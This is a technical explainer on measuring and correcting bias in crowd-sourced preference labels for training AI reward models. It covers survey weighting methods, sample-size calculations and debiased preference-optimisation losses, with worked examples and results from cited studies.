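The two groups disagree on 260 pairs, or 26%, which is much more than the bias of 10 points because many of the disagreements cancel out. Survey statisticians measure both quantities by interviewing some people again. According to the US National Science Foundation, the 2010 census repeated its questions by phone for a sample of households. Outside Puerto Rico, the answers differed in 1% of cases for sex and 6% for race. Disagreement about which of two answers is better will usually be far more common.

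MultiPref uses this design. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with graduate degrees in the relevant field. Jha compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

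Jha treats the 9.2% as a lower bound, since pairs on which each group is unanimous are probably easier than the rest. Across the whole dataset, the two groups picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule Jha used to settle splits within each group. The rule mattered so much because the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of all pairs. A developer should choose its rule before seeing the results, and should keep the pairs that divide its trusted raters, because without them it would measure the crowd's bias only on easy cases.

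Sometimes the two groups judge different pairs, but both datasets record the same features, such as the topic and language of the prompt, the length of the answers and the age of the rater. If both sets are random samples from the same pool of pairs, the developer can still estimate the average gap. In the example, it would compare the crowd's 64% with a trusted rate of about 53%, and the estimate would be roughly as precise as before. It could also estimate the gap within each topic or language.

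The groups' overall rates of preferring the longer answer, 64% and 53%, don't determine how often the groups would disagree about the same pair. Both might prefer the longer answer in as few as 17% of pairs or as many as 53%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 11% to 83% of pairs. A developer needs much more information than this to learn which crowd labels to distrust.

Survey researchers run into this problem when they combine surveys of different people. Rässler describes how market researchers match data on what people buy with separate data on what they read and watch. *Statistical matching using fractional imputation* explains that the usual method is to find "statistical twins", people in the two surveys with the same recorded features. This method assumes that, among people with the same features, the answers collected only in one survey are independent of those collected only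 in the other. For preference data, this would mean that among pairs with the same features, the crowd's vote doesn't help predict the trusted verdict.

That is hard to believe, because both groups read the same answers and an obvious mistake will put both off. If the verdicts in the table were independent, both groups would have preferred the longer answer in about 334 pairs, but they did so in 450. Recorded features might account for part of that excess, but the developer couldn't tell how much. *Statistical matching Informative sampling and nonresponse* warns that such assumptions are generally hard to confirm. One remedy it lists is another sample that records both variables, so the developer would have to collect some pairs labelled by both groups after all.

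The comparison is weakest when the trusted and crowd sets share only a topic. Suppose that doctors have written and judged one set of medical pairs, while the crowd has judged medical conversations from a live product. If the two groups differ by 11 points in how often they prefer the longer answer, the gap may come entirely from differences between the two sets of pairs. For example, the product's pairs might often set a useless one-line reply against a full explanation, while the doctors' pairs compare two adequate answers. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the crowd's bias.

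Many existing datasets don't allow anything better. Jha wanted to include PRISM, but only one participant rated each conversation. HelpSteer2, another popular dataset, contains combined scores with no record of who gave the ratings. A developer can avoid both problems cheaply by having some pairs judged more than once and keeping each rater's label.

### Getting a crowd vote for every trusted pair

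When the developer picks its trusted pairs from the crowd set, each pair already has a crowd vote. But the trusted set often contains prompts that aren't in the crowd set, or answers from a newer model that the crowd has never seen.

If the "crowd" is an AI judge, the developer can measure its bias by running it on the trusted pairs. The setup, including the prompt, has to be exactly the same as the one used to label the crowd set. Small changes can alter the verdicts, so bias measured under a different setup may not match the bias in the crowd labels. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref and found that they reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. For one judge, changing just the output format left only 47% of its verdicts the same.

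A human crowd is harder to consult again. The developer can show the trusted pairs to users or hire crowdworkers, but hired workers may not judge as the original users did. The developer can instead train a model to predict the crowd's votes, but any error in its predictions becomes part of the measured bias. Suppose the trusted labels favor the longer answer in 53% of pairs and the crowd would favor it in 64%. If the model predicts 60%, the measured bias will be 7 points instead of 11. The model is needed most for prompts unlike those the crowd voted on, and its predictions are likely to be worst on those prompts.

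An off-the-shelf AI judge is a poor substitute for the crowd. Jha's three judges agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 points more often than with the experts, but they matched the crowd only 40% to 46% of the time on pairs where the two groups' majority verdicts differed. A developer using any stand-in should collect real crowd votes on a few hundred randomly chosen trusted pairs and check the stand-in's predictions against them.

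### Random selection with recorded probabilities

Methods for correcting cheap labels rely on items that have both a cheap and a trusted label. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) describes how two leading methods compare the labels on those items to offset the bias in the rest. This works only if the double-labelled items are representative of the rest.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) shows how to guarantee that. Experts must label a probability sample, which means every item in the dataset has a known, non-zero chance of being selected. Picking 100 of 10,000 documents at random, for example, gives each a 1% chance. With a large enough sample, the corrected estimates are then reliable however biased the cheap labels are. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*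 (2026) confirms that such methods need no assumption about errors in the cheap labels. Because researchers control how the sample is selected, they don't have to rely on assumptions about the crowd's behavior, which they usually can't check.

Even highly accurate labels need this check. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, cheap labels were right 90% of the time, but 95% confidence intervals from an analysis that ignored the labeling errors contained the true value only 40% of the time.

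The selection probabilities don't have to be equal. Suppose 10,000 of the developer's 100,000 pairs are medical, and the developer wants to examine those more closely. It could choose 500 medical pairs and 500 others. Each selected medical pair then stands for 20 pairs in the crowd set, and each other selected pair stands for 180. If the crowd's bias is 19 points on medical pairs and 9 points elsewhere, a simple average over the sample gives 14 points. Weighting each pair by the number it stands for gives the correct figure of 10 points.

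The developer can also favour pairs where its reward model is uncertain or the crowd vote was close, as long as every other pair keeps some chance of selection. It should save the selection probabilities when it draws the sample, because they are difficult to reconstruct later. Very small probabilities are risky because a pair selected with a probability of 1 in 10,000 stands for 10,000 pairs, so a single odd verdict could swing the estimate.

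Hand-picked "good examples" can't measure bias because most pairs never had a chance of being picked. A manager looking for padded answers that the crowd wrongly liked will choose from the 180 pairs in the upper right of the table, and will find a bias of 100 points. A colleague choosing clear cases for a training manual will draw mostly from the 740 pairs on which the two groups agree, and will find almost no bias. Even with thousands of examples, neither would get closer to the actual bias of 10 points. Many good examples are also single model answers, with no second answer to compare them to. Hand-picked examples are useful for teaching raters, but the developer should keep them out of the sample that measures bias.

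Even a perfect random draw from the crowd set only measures bias on the kinds of prompts and answers the crowd set contains.

### How many pairs to label

To find the margin of error in the example, score each pair +1 if only the crowd prefers the longer answer, −1 if only the trusted raters do, and 0 if they agree. The average score is (180 − 80)/1,000 = 0.10, which is the bias. The variance of the scores is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the bias:

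0.26 − 0.10² = 0.25

The standard deviation is therefore 0.5. Dividing it by √1,000 gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is from about 7 to 13 points.

This interval accounts for chance in which pairs were sampled, but not in which raters the developer hired. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by a difficult item, by a rater's stable tendencies and by passing lapses such as fatigue. Having each rater judge more pairs averages out the lapses but not the stable tendencies. Suppose that ten raters represent a larger group and judge 100 pairs each, and that people in that group differ in how often they prefer longer answers, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error then rises from 1.6 to about 3 points. Spreading the same 1,000 labels across more raters would reduce it. The extra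 uncertainty does not arise if the developer wants to measure only those ten raters' preferences, as it might if they were the company's own policy team.

Leaving differences between raters aside, a developer that wants to know the bias to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, needs:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,070 pairs

The required sample size is nearly the same for a crowd set of 100 million pairs as for one of 100,000. The rate of disagreement matters more. If the groups disagreed on 40% of pairs and the bias were still 10 points, the developer would need about 1,670 pairs. A pilot with 100 or 200 pairs is therefore worthwhile to estimate the rate before the developer commits its budget. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many pairs.

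The developer needs many more trusted pairs if it wants separate answers for different parts of the data. To measure the bias to within 3 points in each of ten languages, it needs about 1,070 pairs per language, or 10,700 in total, assuming similar rates of disagreement. If it spreads 1,070 pairs over the ten languages instead, each gets 107 and the margin grows to about 9.5 points. A language with a bias of 9 points could then easily appear to have none. Even with the full 10,700, the margin on the difference between two languages is about 4.2 points, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals misses the true value.

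## Weighting the crowd to match the target population

Part of the crowd's bias comes from who voted. A developer that knows how its voters differ from the people whose judgment it wants can reduce this bias by giving some votes more weight than others. Survey researchers have several methods for calculating these weights. All of them require facts such as age or language about both the voters and the target population, but no trusted labels. Weighting corrects selection bias but not label bias.

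### Poststratification

The simplest method sorts voters into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the crowd

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its users prefer a chatty answer to a plain one. Each voter has voted once. Frequent users cast 80% of the votes but make up only 40% of all users:

| | Share of crowd | Share of target | Weight | Voters preferring the chatty answer |
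|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent users** | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 70% |
| **Occasional users** | 20% | 60% | 3 | 50% |

The raw share for the chatty answer is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. The weighted share is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%.

Uneven weights increase random error, because the result now depends heavily on a few people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, counting random error only, is:

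(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 10,000 votes, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 20,000, so weighting cuts the effective sample size in half, to 5,000.

The weighted share is right only if, within each group, the people who voted have the same preferences as the people who did not. Suppose that very few occasional users vote, and that those who never vote would prefer the chatty answer only 40% of the time. The true share is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%. Weighting has cut the error from 14 points to 6, but the 95% confidence interval, from about 56.6% to 59.4%, still excludes the true share. An error of 6 points is typical of a random sample of about 70 people, and 14 points of a sample of about 13. So the weights were worth using, but the developer knows far less than 5,000 votes would suggest. The developer can't detect the problem from the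 votes, because they would look the same if the true share were 58%.

Thumbs data break this assumption directly, because satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same age, language and habits still click at different rates.

The target shares also depend on whether every user or every conversation should count equally. If frequent users each have ten times as many conversations as occasional users, they account for 87% of conversations. Weighting the same votes to represent conversations instead of people gives 67%, almost the same as the raw 66%, so the crowd is hardly biased as a sample of conversations, though it is badly biased as a sample of users.

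### Raking and calibration

Poststratification becomes impractical with many features. Three levels of usage, five age bands and ten languages make 150 groups. Some have very few voters and some have none, and no weight can make up for a group with no voters. The developer may also know how many users speak Portuguese and how many are over 65, but not how many Portuguese speakers are over 65.

Raking needs only the population total for each feature. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) describe the procedure in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, a Pew Research Center report. The researcher adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on the first feature, then does the same for the second. The second adjustment usually breaks the match on the first, so the researcher repeats the cycle until the sample matches on every feature.

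In a sample of 1,000 votes, suppose 700 come from frequent users who speak English and 100 come from each of the other three combinations of usage and language. The target is still 40% frequent users, and it is also 50% English speakers. Adjusting for usage leaves English speakers with 65% of the weighted votes. Adjusting for language lowers their share to 50%, but it also lowers the share of frequent users to 34%. A second adjustment for usage restores the 40% and leaves English speakers at 53%. A few more rounds bring both percentages to their targets, and the 100 votes from occasional users who speak other languages then make up 41% of the weighted total.

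Raking calculates each final weight by multiplying one factor for usage by another for language, so it keeps the crowd's pattern of how usage and language go together. If that pattern is different in the population, the usage and language totals will match but the four groups will still have the wrong sizes.

Raking belongs to a family of methods that survey researchers call calibration. These methods change the starting weights as little as possible while making the weighted total of each feature, x, equal its known total in the population:

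Σ wᵢxᵢ = population total of x

The feature can also be numeric. For example, a developer could weight voters so that their average conversation length matches the average for all users.

### Propensity weights

Another approach is to estimate each person's probability of voting from their recorded features. Statisticians call this probability the propensity, π(x). Each vote gets a weight of 1/π(x), so the weighted share is:

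Σ (yᵢ / π(xᵢ)) / Σ (1 / π(xᵢ))

y is 1 if the voter prefers the chatty answer and 0 if not, and the sums run over the voters. If 10,000 of the product's million users vote, they include 8,000 of the 400,000 frequent users (2%) and 2,000 of the 600,000 occasional users (0.33%). Their weights are 50 and 300, the same ratio as 0.5 to 3, so the result is again 58%. Propensity weights become more useful when there are many features, because a regression can combine the features without a separate group for every combination.

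The votes alone can't show who was likely to vote. Survey researchers therefore use a reference sample, a random sample of the population that records the same features. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* shows how to fit the regression so that, for every feature:

Σ xᵢ over the voters = Σ dᵢ π(xᵢ) xᵢ over the reference sample

The number d is how many people in the population each member of the reference sample represents. If x marks frequent users, the left side counts the frequent users who voted, and the right side is the number the regression predicts.

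Pooling the two samples, predicting the probability p that each person came from the crowd, and weighting each vote by 1/p gives a biased estimate. This is because p is the chance of being in one sample instead of the other, not the chance that a member of the population votes. Suppose each sample has 1,000 people, with 800 frequent users in the crowd and 400 in the reference sample. Then p is two-thirds for frequent users and a quarter for occasional users. The resulting weights, 1.5 and 4, make frequent users 60% of the total and give an estimate of 62%. In the paper's simulation, the unadjusted average was 28% too high, weighting by 1/p left it 14 to 17% too high, and the correct method brought the error below 0.5%. If the reference sample is a simple random one, the developer can fix the problem by weighting each vote by (1 − p)/p instead. In the example, this gives weights of 0.5 and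 3 again.

In the paper, a researcher who knows the features of everyone in the population is hypothetical, but a company with a live product may have logs of how often each user visits, in what language, and whether they voted. It can then estimate propensities directly from those features. It still needs a reference sample for anything the logs leave out, such as users' education or what they want from the assistant.

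### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of weighting the votes, a developer can fit a model, m(x), that predicts from a person's features how likely they are to prefer the chatty answer. Averaging its predictions over the reference sample gives another estimate for the population. This goes wrong if the model of preferences is wrong, just as propensity weighting goes wrong if the model of who votes is wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines them:

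estimate = average of m(x) over the reference sample + weighted average of (y − m(x)) over the voters

The second term uses the propensity weights to correct errors in the predictions. Suppose m(x) ignores usage and predicts 66% for everyone, so the first term is 66%. The true share is 4 points higher among frequent users and 16 points lower among occasional users. With the right weights, the second term is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 16 = −8 points, and the estimate is 58%. If instead the predictions are right, at 70% and 50%, but the developer mistakenly weights every vote equally, the first term is already 58% and the second is zero because the votes match the predictions on average. The method is consistent if either model is right, meaning that the estimate approaches the correct value as the samples grow. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 66%, the same as the raw share.

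In the simulation, the estimate did stay accurate when the researchers left an important feature out of one model, but they didn't test leaving it out of both. That mistake is likely in practice, since a feature that nobody recorded will be missing from both models. The method also still depends on the assumption about non-voters. If the silent occasional users prefer the chatty answer 40% of the time, the estimate will still be 58%, even if both models fit the recorded data perfectly.

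The paper also applies these methods to 9,301 opt-in respondents whom Pew surveyed in 2015. Weighting, prediction and doubly robust estimation gave very similar results when they used basic demographics. Adding features that included volunteer work markedly lowered the estimates of how many people took part in school groups and service organisations. The earlier agreement between the methods therefore did not show that basic demographics were sufficient.

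A developer may also have too few voters in a small group, such as speakers of one language, to fit a reliable model. *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such groups by using data from similar people. To estimate an average for people aged 25 to 29, for example, a researcher might model who takes part using data from everyone aged 18 to 39. This reduces random error but assumes that the same model holds across the wider age range.

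### Tests of survey weighting

The Health and Retirement Study, a large random-sample survey of older Americans, allowed a direct test of weighting because it included people with and without internet access. In 2002, about 30% of its respondents had access. *Selection Bias in Web Surveys and the Use of Propensity Scores* (Schonlau, van Soest and colleagues, 2009) weighted the answers from this group alone and compared the results with those from the full sample. The weights used race, gender, education, age, marital status, income, home ownership and self-rated health.

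Weighting reduced the average gap between the estimates and the full-sample figures from 6.5 to 3.7 percentage points, but about 40% of the adjusted estimates still differed significantly. The weights worked fairly well for most health questions. For example, the estimated rate of high blood pressure rose from 44.0% to 51.7%, close to the correct 54.8%. They worked less well for stock ownership, where the estimate fell from 50.8% to 42.0% but the correct figure was 35.0%. People with internet access were evidently more likely to own stocks than others with similar incomes and education.

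Weighting also reduced the effective sample size by nearly four-fifths, though in a survey this large the remaining bias generally mattered more than the random error. Differences in how people answered could not explain the gaps, since the same people had answered the same questions in the same survey. But the test covered only internet access, not willingness to volunteer for an online survey, so it may understate the problem in a real crowd.

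The Pew report compared more than 30,000 interviews with volunteers from three opt-in panels against 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. Mercer and colleagues tried raking, propensity weighting and matching, both separately and in combination. Matching keeps the volunteers who most resemble members of a representative sample. The average bias was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and no procedure brought it below 6.

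The choice of features mattered more than the choice of technique. Adding political features, such as party and voter registration, to basic demographics removed another 1.4 points of bias on average, while the more complex techniques never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. The political features helped most with questions about political engagement, where the bias fell from 22.3 points to 10.6. They made little difference to questions about family composition and slightly worsened the results on personal finance. Larger samples barely helped. After raking on both sets of features, the average bias was 6.3 points with either 2,000 or 8,000 interviews.

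Weighting worked better in a more recent test. In *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) gave the same survey to a random sample of Americans and a group of Twitter users in 2022. After exclusions, the random sample had 1,972 people and the Twitter sample had 822. The Twitter users were younger, better educated and more liberal. Weights based on demographics, political ideology, and psychological and technology-related traits reconciled the two samples on 25 of 27 political attitudes.

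Ideology is closely related to political attitudes, so these weights were well suited to the questions. The benchmark was also a survey, which can have errors of its own, and samples of this size can easily miss a gap of 3 or 4 points. Still, like the other two tests, this result suggests that weighting works best when the features predict the answers. For preference data, that probably means asking people what they use an assistant for and how much detail they like, as well as their age and education.

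### Weights in preference data and training

Age seems to affect which AI models people prefer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to compare 28 models in pairs. The study estimated an overall score for each model and adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, then averaged the adjustments, weighted by census shares. This is a form of poststratification that avoids treating every combination of features as a separate group.

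A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small differences in preference could shift them several places. The participants had also all chosen to join Prolific, and the researchers had no random sample to check whether older people on the platform judge like other older people. The results are a good reason to record participants' ages, but they do not establish that the weighted ranking is correct for the public.

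In training, the weights must improve a model's predictions, not just an average. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do, using models that detect offensive language. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates poststratification weights and copies labels from under-represented groups until the mix matches the population.

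The PAIR simulation used 3,000 tweets, each with 12 human labels, to model a population split equally between two types of annotator. One type was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely, by the same margin of 5 to 30 percentage points. A balanced training set had six labels of each type per tweet. Deleting three from the more sensitive type left six and three, which gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2, so PAIR makes one extra copy of each of the more sensitive type's three remaining labels. This restores the total to 12 labels per tweet, but the copies add no information. By the formula for uneven weights, the 12 labels carry about as much information as 8 equally weighted ones.

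The researchers trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on each set. They then measured its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive matched the share of the original annotators who had called it offensive. With unbalanced labels, the average gap between the two grew as the two types of annotator differed more. With PAIR, the gap stayed about as small as with balanced labels. The accuracy of the model's yes-or-no predictions hardly differed between the sets.

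Better calibration would be valuable in a reward model even without better accuracy. In the earlier example, the chatty answer's share is 66% before weighting, 58% after weighting and 52% under the true preferences. It wins in all three cases, so a test of which answer wins would show no difference. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these shares into score leads of 0.66, 0.32 and 0.08, and a larger lead pushes the assistant harder toward chattiness. Weighting would halve that push, although the true preferences justify only about an eighth of it. A developer could apply the weights without copying any data by multiplying each pair's contribution to the training error by its weight.

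PAIR showed no clear benefit for hate speech, which was rare in the data, though it showed signs of improvement on tweets the annotators disagreed about. The experiment also favoured weighting, because annotator type was the only source of bias and the researchers knew everyone's type, so the key assumption held by design. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators are more complicated and that it is hard to know which of their characteristics matter. They tested PAIR on classifying single tweets, not on comparing answers.

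### Missing information about raters

Most preference datasets lack the information that these methods need. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the answers and the label, often with a timestamp, but do not reliably identify the rater. Without an identifier, a developer can't tell whether 1,000 votes came from 1,000 people or from ten. Company reports may not provide the missing information either. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their work, notes that Google's first Gemini report mentions considering annotators' age, gender presentation and ethnicity for certain projects, but doesn't make clear whether these included preference data.

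One reason for the gap is that an ordinary reward model doesn't use this information, since it scores an answer without any data about the reader. Public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena rely on anonymous volunteers, and asking for personal details might drive some of them away. Some details, such as ethnicity and politics, are also sensitive. Eckman and colleagues warn that collecting or releasing annotators' characteristics can raise confidentiality concerns and may require an ethics review, and that some annotators give false information. Even accurate information is useful for weighting only if the developer knows the corresponding figures for the population, which a census can supply for age but not for how much detail people like in an answer.

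Developers can avoid much of this trouble in new data by storing a pseudonymous identifier and a few broad features with each vote. They can then ask a random sample of users, including people who never vote, the same background questions as the voters, in the same words. If the people in this sample also judge some pairs, developers can learn whether occasional users who don't vote prefer the chatty answer 50% of the time or 40%.

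## Correcting crowd labels with pairs that both groups judged

Weighting cannot remove a habit that all the crowd raters share. Pairs that both groups judged show such a habit directly, and a developer can use them to remove its average effect from the whole crowd set.

### Subtracting the average error

The basic method, prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, describe it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. Here the crowd's votes take the place of the predictions. The developer calculates a quantity from all the crowd labels, estimates the crowd's average error on the double-labelled pairs, and subtracts it:

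corrected estimate = crowd average on all pairs − (crowd average − trusted average on the double-labelled pairs)

In the running example, the crowd prefers the longer answer in 64% of 100,000 pairs. On the 1,000 double-labelled pairs, the crowd prefers it 63% of the time and the trusted raters 53%:

64% − (63% − 53%) = 54%

Rearranging the sum shows why the crowd's quality cannot bias the result:

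53% + (64% − 63%) = 54%

The trusted raters' 53% is already an unbiased estimate, because the developer chose the pairs at random. The bracket is the difference between the crowd's rate in the full set and its rate in the sample, so it only adjusts for how the sample happens to differ from the full set. It averages zero over many random draws, whether the crowd votes carefully, votes at random or always picks the worse answer.

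The double-labelled pairs have to be a random sample of the same mix of pairs. If the developer double-labelled only medical pairs, where the crowd's bias is 19 points, the estimate would be 45%. A sample drawn with unequal but known probabilities also works if the developer weights the pairs to account for those probabilities.

The corrected estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 1.6 points, almost all of it from the 1,000 double-labelled pairs. The trusted labels alone give 53% with the same standard error, so the 100,000 crowd votes have not made the estimate more precise. The trusted verdicts have a variance of 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.25, and the differences between the two groups' verdicts have the same variance. The correction replaces the first source of random error with the second, so it improves on the trusted labels alone only when the groups agree more closely than they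 do here.

If the two groups disagreed on 14% of pairs instead of 26%, with the same 10-point bias, the standard error would be about 1.15 points. Without the crowd's labels, the developer would need about 1,900 trusted labels to match that precision. When a question splits the trusted raters roughly evenly, the gain from using the crowd's labels disappears once the groups disagree on about a quarter of pairs, although a developer can recover some of it by tuning the strength of the correction.

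### From an average to a training loss

A thousand trusted pairs may be too few to train a reward model, but the same subtraction also works on the loss. The loss measures how poorly the model fits the labels, and training minimises it.

Let h be the reward model's score for the longer answer in a pair minus its score for the shorter one, and let σ(h) be the Bradley-Terry probability that the longer answer wins. The loss is −log σ(h) if the label favours the longer answer and −log σ(−h) if it favours the shorter one, so changing the label from longer to shorter adds exactly h to the loss. To find the correction, the developer takes the pairs that both groups judged, adds h for each one where only the crowd chose the longer answer, and subtracts h for each one where only the trusted raters did. Pairs on which the groups agree add zero. The developer then divides the total by the number of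 pairs that both groups judged and adds the result to the crowd's loss.

If a crude reward model gives every longer answer the same lead, h, the correction is (0.18 − 0.08) × h, or 0.10h. The uncorrected loss is lowest when σ(h) is 0.64, a lead of 0.58. The corrected loss is lowest when σ(h) is 0.54, a lead of 0.16. Training with the correction would therefore push the assistant toward longer answers a little over a quarter as hard as training without it.

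Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO, which trains the assistant directly on preference pairs. Their method, Debiased DPO, minimises:

(1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)]

The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss, ℓ, over N pairs labelled by an AI judge. The second is over n pairs labelled by both people and the AI judge. The term in square brackets is how much the judge's label changes the loss on a pair, so its average estimates the error in the first sum. The weight w is 1 when both sets of answers come from the same model, and otherwise adjusts for the difference.

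Xia and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the trained assistant can fall short of the best possible one. One part of the limit shrinks as N grows, and another is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge and the people disagree. Keeping the latter part the same size takes a fifth as many human labels when the judge disagrees on 5% of pairs as when it disagrees on 25%.

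In their main experiments, they started with correct labels, reversed a random 40% of them to imitate a poor AI judge, and restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. They trained a 125-million-parameter model to write positive film reviews, using a dataset with 25,000 training reviews, and 1.5-billion-parameter models to summarise forum posts and answer questions. In another test, a small language model provided the cheap labels and a larger one stood in for people, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs.

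| Task | Source of the correct labels | Mixed labels, no correction | Debiased DPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | AI model | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| **Summaries** | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| **Dialogue** | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| **Dialogue, small AI judge** | Larger AI model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The figures are win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for summaries and dialogue. They all come from the less random of two settings for generating text. Automatic evaluators chose all the winners.

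The correction clearly beat mixing the labels, but the bad labels were reversed at random, so they were not biased toward any kind of answer. The comparison also leaves out a model trained only on the correct 20% of labels. That model might have done well, because when labels disagree at random 40% of the time, a corrected average has a variance of 0.40 per pair, against 0.25 for an average of the trusted labels alone. The table therefore shows that a developer should not treat good and bad labels alike, but it does not show whether using both is better than using only the good ones.

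### Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption

Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When people agree almost unanimously, the win rate is close to 100%, which requires a very large score gap. Training the assistant to increase its score can then overwhelm the penalty that keeps it close to its original version.

Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, the second method from Xia and colleagues, aims to maximise the probability that a person prefers the new assistant's answer to a reference model's, minus the usual penalty. It does not use scores. At each training step, the assistant answers a set of prompts, the reference model answers each prompt twice, and the AI judge estimates how often the assistant wins. The method then estimates the judge's error from the human-labelled pairs and subtracts it from that win rate. A pair counts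 for more if the assistant and the reference model would be likely to write its two answers, so the weights have to change as the assistant changes during training.

As in doubly robust estimation, part of the method's error depends on the product of two other errors, one in the judge's preferences and one in the estimate of how the human-labelled answers were produced. However, the proof that the method makes the best possible use of the data assumes that the judge's preferences converge to people's as the samples grow. A crowd with a lasting preference for longer answers would not meet that condition.

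The experiments covered the same three tasks, but AI models supplied all the "human" labels because people could not judge new answers during training. The debiased method beat its uncorrected counterpart in all seven comparisons, for example by 87.4% to 79.9% on film reviews and 71.7% to 66.2% on summaries. But an older uncorrected variant that trains on a fixed set of pairs did better than the debiased method in four of the seven. Adding a term for the human labels improved the debiased method every time, so the basic version probably gave those labels too little influence.

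### DeDPO and image models

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, train image generators with nearly the same corrected loss, and they do report results from training on the human labels alone. They took 5,000 pairs of images with human preferences, kept the human labels on 1,250, and had an AI model that can read images label the rest. The scores below come from PickScore, an automatic measure trained on people's choices between images.

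| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| **1,250 human** | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| **1,250 human, 3,750 AI, no correction** | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| **1,250 human, 3,750 AI, DeDPO** | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| **5,000 human** | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, the cheap labels were about as useful as 3,750 additional human labels. The standard deviation across 15 test runs was about 0.01, so random variation in the generated test images does not explain the gains. On a second dataset the differences were much smaller, and for Stable Diffusion 1.5 plain mixing scored slightly higher than DeDPO (21.69 versus 21.66).

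Pham and colleagues also replaced the AI judge, which agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, with one that agreed on about 50%. According to the theory, labels no better than coin flips should add nothing to the 1,250 human ones. That held for SDXL, which scored 22.57, the same as with human labels alone. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.90, almost as high as with the better judge. Something other than information in the AI judge's labels must have raised the Stable Diffusion 1.5 score, and it may have contributed to the main result too.

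Adding more AI labels hardly helped DeDPO. With the human labels fixed at about 1,200, its score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the number of AI-labelled pairs rose from about 4,000 to about 99,000. The same should hold in the running example, because almost all of its random error comes from the double-labelled pairs.

Pham and colleagues also show that the corrected loss is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. If 1 means that the second image won and 0 that the first did, each double-labelled pair gets the label:

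cheap label + (number of all pairs / number of double-labelled pairs) × (human label − cheap label)

With 1,250 double-labelled pairs out of 5,000, the multiplier is 4. A pair that the judge labelled 1 and a person labelled 0 gets a label of −3. In the running example the multiplier is 100, so the same pair would get a label of −99.

When a label falls below 0 or above 1, the loss on that pair has no minimum, so a model flexible enough to fit the pair individually can keep lowering the loss by making the score gap more extreme. The corrected loss is unbiased for any fixed model, but training selects for low loss and may produce a model that gets it from extreme score gaps on a few hundred disagreements. Both papers' proofs assume bounded scores. A developer can similarly cap the scores, and can stop training when the loss on separate trusted pairs starts to rise.

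The cheap labeller must also not have been trained on the trusted pairs used to measure its errors. A model trained on those pairs will tend to reproduce their labels, so its estimated error will shrink toward zero even though it is still wrong on other pairs. Pham and colleagues point out that this happens when the model in training supplies its own cheap labels. Using half of the trusted set for training and the other half for measuring errors would prevent this, but they report that with so few labels both the training and the measurement become much worse.

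### When people supply the cheap labels

In all these experiments, the cheap labels come from AI judges or simulated mistakes. If the trusted set contains pairs that the crowd has not judged, getting the missing labels is harder with a human crowd than with an AI judge or a simulation.

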